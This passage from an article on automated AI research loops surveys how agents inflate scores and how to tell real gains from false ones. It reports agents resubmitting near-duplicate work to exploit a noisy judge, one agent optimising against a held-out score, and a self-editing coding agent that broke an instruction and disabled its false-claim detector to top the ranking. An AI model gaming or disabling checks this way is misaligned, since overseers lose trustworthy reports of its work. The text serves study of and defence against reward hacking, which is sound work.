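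Three case studies can't establish that explanation, because the two tasks differ in too many other ways. The agents could check whether a backdoor survived further training, but no comparable check exists for whether a blog post is good. The researcher's draft didn't score highly either, so resubmission may have raised the score more reliably than better writing. The assignment also fixed the post's conclusion in advance, which the team thinks may have encouraged misbehaviour. A better test would give the backdoor agents a metric with room to rise, and the blog agents a judge that always gives the same text the same score.

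The case studies give better evidence of whether the behaviour recurs. When the team repeated the backdoor project with one fewer agent, the agents again built harder tests. When it repeated the blog project with a different model, more time and no interventions, the agents again resubmitted identical work. One rerun of each task is enough to show that neither outcome was a fluke, but not to estimate how often either would happen.

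In the blog rerun, one agent restarted with an empty context, stopped resubmitting and collected data from an online forum. When it lost first place on the leaderboard, it went back to chasing the score. This suggests that competition may be part of the cause. Removing the leaderboard might help, although the team doesn't report trying this.

Telling an agent what the score is for may not stop it from exploiting the score. A reader who commented on the post had asked Claude to write an image-processing program and explained that the true goal was to do well on a hidden test set. Claude's last 13 submissions were versions of one algorithm with different random seeds. But the reader had also required 20 submissions, so Claude had to keep submitting even if it had run out of ideas.

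### Independent measurements of a speech system

An agent can make real progress while its own measurements overstate that progress. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Automate Reinforcement Learning for Text-to-Speech?*, asked an agent to improve CosyVoice2, a system that reads text aloud. They scored the results with a second set of models that they hid from the agent.

The agent first reproduced and improved a published method for training the part of the system that predicts units of speech. When this failed to reduce the number of poor recordings, the researchers pointed out the problem without suggesting a solution. The agent then surveyed the literature and switched to training the part that turns those units into sound. *Bad cases*, recordings with a predicted naturalness below 3 or too many wrong words or characters, fell from 13.4 to 6.1 per cent, as measured by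 the hidden models.

For this second stage, the agent added a term to the reward that concentrated on recordings near the threshold of 3:

naturalness reward = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(u − 3) ÷ 0.15))

Here u is the naturalness predicted by a model used in training. Raising u from 2.7 to 3.3 increases the reward from 0.12 to 0.88, but raising it by another 0.6 adds only 0.12. The agent applied this term to Mandarin but not to English.

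| Test recordings | Naturalness gain, model used in training | Naturalness gain, hidden model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 0.261 | 0.183 | 1.43 |
| Difficult Mandarin | 0.319 | 0.204 | 1.56 |
| English | 0.121 | 0.136 | 0.89 |

The model used in training overstated the gain on Mandarin by 43 to 56 per cent, so about two thirds of the apparent gain was real by the hidden model's measure. The two models roughly agreed on English, where the new term played no part, so a difference in their scales probably doesn't explain the disagreement on Mandarin. The new term is a likely cause, though a single comparison language can't rule out other differences.

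Chen, Su and colleagues call this reward hacking, but they report no evidence that the agent could have recognised that the term departed from its task. Aiming at recordings near the threshold is also a reasonable way to reduce bad cases. The result looks more like the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues measured than like deliberate resubmission to a noisy judge.

The study's other main failure also began outside the agent, when the software that managed the project copied the held-out test set into the agent's instructions. An automatic check for such leaks ran 26 times and caught nothing, because it covered the agent's proposed methods but not its instructions. The researchers later used a complete log to identify nine affected records. They place the leak in three late attempts at training the first part of the system, all made after the version they kept, so it probably didn't inflate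 that version's results.

The human researchers made a similar mistake with the scores when they combined the two improved parts. They had to choose how strongly to apply the changes to the second part. The score used in training kept rising with strength, but a hidden measure of similarity to the original speaker peaked at half strength. They chose full strength, and bad cases fell further, to 5.4 per cent, but the voices resembled the speakers less than they had before any training.

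### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some self-improving systems leave a model's weights unchanged and rewrite the program around it, which controls its tools, memory and search. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a coding agent that edits its own program. The system tests each new version on a coding benchmark and adds working versions to an archive, from which it picks the next ones to modify. After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50 per cent of the software repairs it attempted on SWE-bench, up from 20 per cent.

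The improvement partly carried over between benchmarks. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, a benchmark with several programming languages. The original agent scored 14.2 per cent there, so the new score was a large improvement, nearly matching the 30.7 per cent scored by an agent developed on Polyglot itself. The agent developed on Polyglot scored only 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0 for the original.

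A separate experiment aimed to stop the underlying model from falsely claiming to have used tools, such as reporting that tests had passed when it hadn't run them. A program scored each version from 0 to 2. The best legitimate version scored 1.67. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had broken an explicit instruction and disabled the detection of false claims instead of solving the problem. The score alone would have ranked this version first, but Zhang and colleagues could identify the edit responsible because the archive recorded every change.

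The agent did this even though the scoring code was hidden from it. Zhang and colleagues say it did so more often when it could see the code, but they give no rates. Hiding the code therefore seems to reduce the exploitation but doesn't prevent it.

The company Weco went further and hid the data used to decide which versions of its agent to keep. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, AIDE². Its agent improves code for AI research tasks using a visible score. An outer loop rewrites the agent, scores each version's final solutions on private data, and adopts a rewrite only if the average private score rises. In eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

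The team then had agents write *kernels*, small programs for graphics processors, to test for false gains on a kind of task not used in selection. The agents optimised each kernel's speed in isolation, and the team measured its performance inside a real training program. A result counted as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 2 per cent faster in isolation but either lost over half of the speed-up in real use or crashed.

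| Agent | Share of 38 tests with false gains |
|---|---|
| Original | 55% |
| After 47 rewrites | 39% |
| After 85 rewrites | 32% |
| Built by people over two years | 39% |

The fall from 55 to 32 per cent amounts to about nine tests out of 38, and the final agent leads the human-built one by about three. The trend is encouraging, but the lead could easily be chance. This definition of hacking also includes honest mistakes in predicting how a kernel will behave in a larger program, so the fall may partly reflect better engineering.

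The experiment also doesn't show that the private data caused the fall. That would require a second run that selected agents on their visible scores, and the team doesn't report one. Nor is it clear from the experiment which rewrites were responsible. One plausible candidate is a reminder in the final agent's prompts that private data will determine the score. Another safeguard, a rule against choosing solutions with unusually lucky scores, never changed the agent's choice in the held-out runs.

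The final agent also included a fix for a scoring script in which one failed case had caused every other case to fail. Srikanth and colleagues present this as the opposite of exploitation, and the change does look legitimate. But it would also tend to raise the agent's score, as an exploit would. An agent that can repair its scorer may also be able to weaken it, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which it has done.

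Longer searches make false gains more common. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026) compares visible and hidden results for three frontier models and five agent designs. Between 10 and 100 steps of optimisation, the share of cases with a visible gain but no real one rose from 26.4 to 57.8 per cent. Across the experiments, the share was 73.8 per cent for kernels and 46.8 per cent for a set of difficult programming contests. Having the agent criticise its own work cut the share for kernels by about 17 to 19 points in some cases, but gave no consistent benefit on the contests and made matters worse in some settings.

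### Finding an exploit

Fixing a verifier removes only the flaws somebody has found, and even a researcher who knows a project well can miss an exploit. In Arcadia Impact's remaining project, agents taught a model invented combinations of concepts. The score rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that the run had gone well. Later analysis showed that one agent had optimised directly against the held-out score, and another had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to benefit from noise.

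The team found these episodes through *check-ins*, in which they copy an agent's conversation partway through a run and ask the copy what its goal is and whether it would behave differently without a competition. A judge model then rates how well the agent's goal and behaviour match the researcher's intentions. In this case the agent openly described what it was doing. But an agent could lie, and a commenter on *automated alignment runs are hard to study* points out that mentioning the competition may influence the answer. The commenter considers the hundreds of submissions better evidence, since they record what the agents did. Resubmitted work is easy to spot in the submissions, but spotting a method that relies on a shortcut in the data requires understanding the method first.

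Models can do some of this reading. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, had agents at Meta write benchmarks that other models would find hard, a goal that could reward impossible tasks or invented evidence. LLM reviewers caught one benchmark that gave away its own answers and another that cited a book chapter when the saved file was only a university's home page. The reviewers used the same model as the agent that wrote the benchmarks, so a reviewer can catch at least some faults in work by its own model. These examples don't show how many faults the reviewers missed. Li and colleagues also used a separate test, HackBench, to measure whether research agents can locate reward hacks, and found that current agents still don't do this well enough.

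## How can real improvement be told from apparent improvement?

Even when nobody has exploited a loop, its test scores can rise without real improvement, because a model doesn't give the same answers every time. Testing a model that has learned nothing new is one way to measure this effect. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave the same tests to an untouched copy of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and to copies that had trained on their own answers.

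### An untrained model that seems to learn

The untouched model answered 200 maths problems in two rounds, once per round. In the second round, it seemed to have lost the ability to solve 9 problems and learned to solve 6 others. Xu and colleagues had set it to always pick the likeliest next word, which should produce identical answers. But servers process requests in batches, and tiny rounding differences between batches can change an answer. Sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4. The model solved one of the "lost" problems in 89.8 per cent of 128 attempts in both rounds.

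Researchers also measure new ability by counting the problems that the original model failed in all 128 attempts and the trained model solves at least once. By this measure, the original model, without further training, gained 7 of the 25 contest problems it had first failed (28 per cent) on a second try. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average has a 53 per cent chance of failing 128 times in a row. If it does, it still has a 47 per cent chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 128 attempts, which would count as a new ability.

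All seven cases were single lucky answers, and requiring two successes removed them. But in 110 comparisons of the untouched model with itself, where any gain is due to chance, the stricter rule still counted 5.8 per cent of unreached problems as newly solved.

The repair that worked was to pool evaluations. Every training run in the study had begun by testing the same untrained model, so Xu and colleagues already had 11 evaluations, or 1,408 attempts at each problem. For each problem, they used Fisher's exact test to ask how surprising the trained model's successes would be if its ability hadn't changed. Suppose the untrained model never succeeded in 1,408 attempts and the trained one succeeded twice in 128. If nothing had changed, those two successes could have fallen anywhere among the 1,536 attempts, and the chance of both landing in the last 128 is:

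(128 ÷ 1,536) × (127 ÷ 1,535) = 0.7%

A single success is weak evidence, because it would have an 8.3 per cent chance of landing there. The method also corrects for testing many problems at once. When Xu and colleagues held out each of the 11 untrained evaluations in turn and treated it as a trained model, the test found no improvements.

They then compared self-training with distillation, in which the learner trains on answers from a stronger model. Two versions of self-training trained the learner on its own answers, keeping either the correct ones or those that matched its majority vote. A third used reinforcement learning to reward agreement with the vote. Of 60 contest problems, the untrained model had solved 22 at most five times in 1,408 attempts. Distillation improved 8 to 11 of these, depending on the run, and self-training improved 0 to 2. Distillation also raised overall accuracy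 more, by 13 to 16 points against at most 3.3, but this didn't fully explain its advantage on the rarely solved problems. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, the difference between the methods was too small to be conclusive. The result therefore applies to making rare successes more common, and leaves open whether self-training can create a new ability.

Models also lost some abilities during self-training. On 1,163 problems of medium difficulty, the learner that trained on its correct answers lost 106 and the one that trained on majority votes lost 88. An untrained model evaluated the same number of times typically lost 8. More than half of the losses were bigger than any change in the untrained model's success rates. The first learner's average accuracy still rose by 5.6 points, because it gained 149 problems. Xu and colleagues chose problems near the edge of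 the model's ability, where losses are easiest to see, so these counts don't show how much a model would forget in general.

A measurement can hide a real improvement or show a false one. The distilled learner seemed to lose even more problems, 177, because it had copied its teacher's wordy style, and the share of its answers cut off by the length limit rose from 16.5 to 65.3 per cent. Accuracy among the answers it finished rose from 65.6 to 84.5 per cent, although this overstates the improvement if it mostly finished the easier problems. In one reinforcement-learning run, by contrast, the majority vote became more accurate on the training problems (77.9 to 85.1 per cent) while the learner was collapsing into endless repetition on the test.

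The study used one model, mathematics problems and three short rounds of training (about 270 updates to a small set of extra weights). Longer training might reach more of the rare problems. The method should apply to other settings more readily than the numbers, but it needs enough repeated evaluations of the untrained model. With only four, the estimated false-gain rate under the two-success rule could have been anywhere from 2.2 to 9.8 per cent. It took nine to bring every estimate within 2 percentage points of the final figure.

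### How often can a loop reuse a test?

An untrained control measures the noise in one comparison, but a loop that tries 150 changes also gets information about its test from each score. Two methods from 2015 limit that information by putting a program between the loop and the test.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call theirs a reusable holdout. The searcher can study the training data freely, but has to submit each question about the held-out data, such as a model's accuracy, to this procedure:

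1. Calculate the answer on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, give or take some random noise, return the training figure.
3. Otherwise, return the held-out figure with noise added, and deduct one from a budget B.
4. Stop answering when the budget runs out.

A searcher whose results hold up learns only that they hold up, so it has little to overfit to. To keep every answer within τ of the truth with high probability, the number of held-out examples must be roughly proportional to:

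(ln m ÷ τ²) × √B

Here m is the number of queries, and the formula leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic terms. Going from 150 queries to 22,500 only doubles ln m. Queries that reveal overfitting are more limiting, because they use up B.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the danger of reusing a held-out set on random records with random labels, 10,000 for training and 10,000 held out. An analyst chose the 500 attributes that seemed to predict the labels best in the training data, kept those that showed the same relationship in the held-out data, and combined them. Measured accuracy on the ordinary held-out set was over 63 per cent, although true accuracy was 50 per cent. The reusable holdout prevented this, but with looser settings than its proof requires. Using the proof's constants, 150 queries with a budget of ten would need about 58 million examples to guarantee answers within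 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. A large network may also do much better on its training data than on new data, in which case almost every query would use up budget.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a simpler method for public competitions:

1. Keep the best score so far.
2. If a new submission beats it by more than a fixed step, publish the new score, rounded to a multiple of that step.
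3. Otherwise, publish the old best score again.

The Ladder gives the same response to every submission that fails to beat the record, so a searcher can't collect hints from small differences between them. With k submissions and n test questions, the error in the best published score is at most of the order of (log(kn) ÷ n)^(1/3). With ordinary scoring, an attacker can create an error of the order of √(k ÷ n), much as the vote among random answer sheets did in the earlier coin-toss example. The Ladder's guarantee doesn't cover submissions that fail to beat the record, and it weakens if each agent in a team has its own Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that M separate accounts require about M times as many questions, so parallel agents should share one Ladder.

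Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, applied a stricter Ladder to AI research agents. It tells the agent only whether a submission beat the record. After T trials and j improvements, the error in the record score is at most:

√(ln(2N ÷ δ) ÷ 2n)

N is the number of ways the improvements could have been spread over the trials, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With 50 trials, seven improvements and 5,000 questions, the guaranteed margin of error is 4.7 points. With 150 trials and 600 questions, it is 15.5 points, which is too wide to show whether a gain of 6 points is real. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 36,000 questions.

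Actual overfitting was much smaller than these worst cases. Bertran and colleagues found little of it on eight datasets, and agents that received one bit of feedback per trial did as well as agents that saw full scores. They attribute this to good methods being simple to describe. A fresh agent that received only the training data and a 32-token description of a method came close to the original result or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. The same procedure also works as a test for overfitting. When the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, 38 of 102 results were badly inflated. Fresh agents with short descriptions could not reproduce any of the 38 inflated results, and failed to reproduce only 6 of the other 64.

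Other agents overfit more. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites experiments on machine-learning competitions in which agents won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often when their final entries were chosen by test score instead of validation score. Part of that difference is luck, because choosing by test score favors entries that happen to suit the test.

### When the loop also writes the test

All these guarantees compare the score on a sample of questions with the score on every question the same source might produce, marked in the same way. A generator could easily write 36,000 questions, which would seem to make the sample large enough. But if the answer key is wrong, the score is only an accurate estimate of how often the learner agrees with the wrong key.

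The guarantees also assume that the source stays fixed and that the searcher learns about the test only through the published scores. A generator that adapts to the learner changes the source every round. If the model that wrote the questions also designs the training, it may already know what is in them. Bertran and colleagues point out that a model could also have memorised test data during its original training. An agent that can edit the scorer changes the quantity that the guarantee covers. Freezing the questions and the scorer, and keeping both away from every model in the loop, deals with most of these problems, but it doesn't correct errors in the answer key or make the tasks realistic.

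Building each new test from the learner's latest failures may also limit improvement. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) studies an idealised version in which people find all of a model's errors and add them to the data for the next model. If each round of training leaves an error rate of ε, a majority vote of the first three models has an error rate of the order of ε². After that, progress may stop because new models can forget what earlier ones knew.

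Wrong labels make a learner's failures more misleading as the learner improves. Suppose 20 of 1,000 questions have a wrong answer key, and the learner answers those correctly but gets 100 others wrong. It is marked wrong on 120 questions, and one in six of those failures is due to the key. Once the learner's real errors fall to 10, two thirds of its failures are due to the key, and a loop that trains on them is training mostly on wrong answers.

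### What an independent test can detect

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked whether years of reuse had led to overfitting on two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet. But the models kept almost the same order, and each point gained on the old tests corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on the new ImageNet. Overfitting would have made gains on the old tests larger than gains on the new ones, so the results showed no sign of it. Scores were probably lower because the new images were harder.

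*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the 11.7-point drop on Recht and colleagues' new test to how its images were chosen. Recht and colleagues had matched new images to old ones by the share of annotators who accepted each label, usually estimated from about ten people. The new images came from a pool with more poor candidates, so a new image with a high share was more likely to be a poor one that had been rated well by chance. Correcting for this left only 3.6 points of the drop unexplained. A lower score on a new test is therefore weak evidence of overfitting unless the untrained model is scored on the same test.

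This history may give too favorable a picture of language models. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) cites Hardt's argument that rankings are much less stable on language-model benchmarks than they were in the ImageNet years. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) found that rewording the questions in six benchmarks left rankings largely unchanged, but warns that the original scores may overstate the models' ability.

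Independent tests differ in what they are independent of.

| Test | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden split of the generated questions | Luck, memorised questions | Wrong keys, narrow or unrealistic tasks |
| Questions from another model family | Errors and habits of one family | Errors that both families share |
| Human-written benchmark | Drift towards tasks that only models write, errors that models share | Memorised answers, skills it doesn't cover |
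| Fresh questions written after training | Memorised answers | Small gains, if there are few questions |
| Use in the world | Failures that nobody wrote a test for | Rare failures, and the causes of common ones |

The easiest check is a hidden split, which is test data kept from the system. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents worked on 151 recordings of Quran recitation while the experimenters withheld another 107 and did the final scoring themselves. This can distinguish a better algorithm from memorised answers, but if all 258 recordings shared a labelling error, it would affect both scores.

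Human-written benchmarks are better evidence about the target, if the learner wasn't trained on them. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) concludes that scores on public benchmarks reflect both memorisation and real generalisation. Hiding a benchmark from the loop, as in the August 2026 alignment experiments, doesn't remove it from a model's earlier training data. Problems published after that data ends avoid this problem. According to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, some models scored sharply lower on such problems, though the sets can be small and noisy. Xu and colleagues used the 2026 contest problems, which were too new for their model to have seen. Only ten of these were rarely solved, so distillation's lead of 6 to 2 on them could have been chance.

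Evaluating a model in real use avoids the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. But users change what they ask as a model improves, so comparing complaints from one month to the next can mislead. Randomly giving some users the old version and others the new one makes the comparison fair. This trial exposes people to any faults the earlier tests missed, so it has to come last.

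### A six-point gain after 150 trials

In an invented example, a loop tries 150 changes, scores each on 600 questions it wrote itself, and reports that the best one raised the learner's score from 50 to 56 per cent. By the earlier calculation, the best of 150 useless changes would typically appear to gain about 5 points. Five more measurements would show how much of the 6-point gain is real.

| Measurement | Result | What it settles |
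|---|---|---|
| Untrained and trained learners answer 2,400 new questions from the frozen generator | +3.5 points | How much was luck |
| People check a sample of the questions on which the two gave different answers | +2.5 points after correction | How much came from wrong keys |
| Both attempt 1,000 fresh, human-written tasks, 16 times each | +2.0 points | Whether the gain reaches the real work |
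| The same attempts, compared task by task with repeated runs of the untrained learner | 40 tasks lost, against 8 by chance | What the gain cost |
| Three new copies train with the winning method, and three train on ordinary data for as long | +1.5 and +1.2 points on average | Whether the loop was responsible |

In the first measurement, if the trained learner newly solves 360 of the 2,400 questions and newly fails 276, the net gain is 84 questions, or 3.5 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval of about 1.4 to 5.6. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain. In the second measurement, people can skip questions on which both learners gave the same answer, since those can't affect the difference in their scores.

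The human-written tasks need repeated attempts because there are fewer of them. With one attempt each and the same rate of changed verdicts, the margin of error would be about 3.2 points either way, too wide to confirm a gain of 2 points. If three quarters of the variation comes from the randomness of single answers, 16 attempts per task would reduce the margin to about 1.7 points.

New training runs matter because a method's result can depend on its random starting conditions. When Xu and colleagues repeated majority-vote training with three different seeds, accuracy on the same 175 problems changed by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. In the invented example, the loop's method beats ordinary training by 0.3 points, a difference too small to distinguish from zero with three runs of each. A team that only wants a better learner might still keep the winning method if it can accept the 40 lost tasks,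 but there is little reason to pay for another 150 trials.

If the results on the 1,000 human-written tasks are used to decide what to change, those tasks become validation data, and the next winner has to be tested on a new set.
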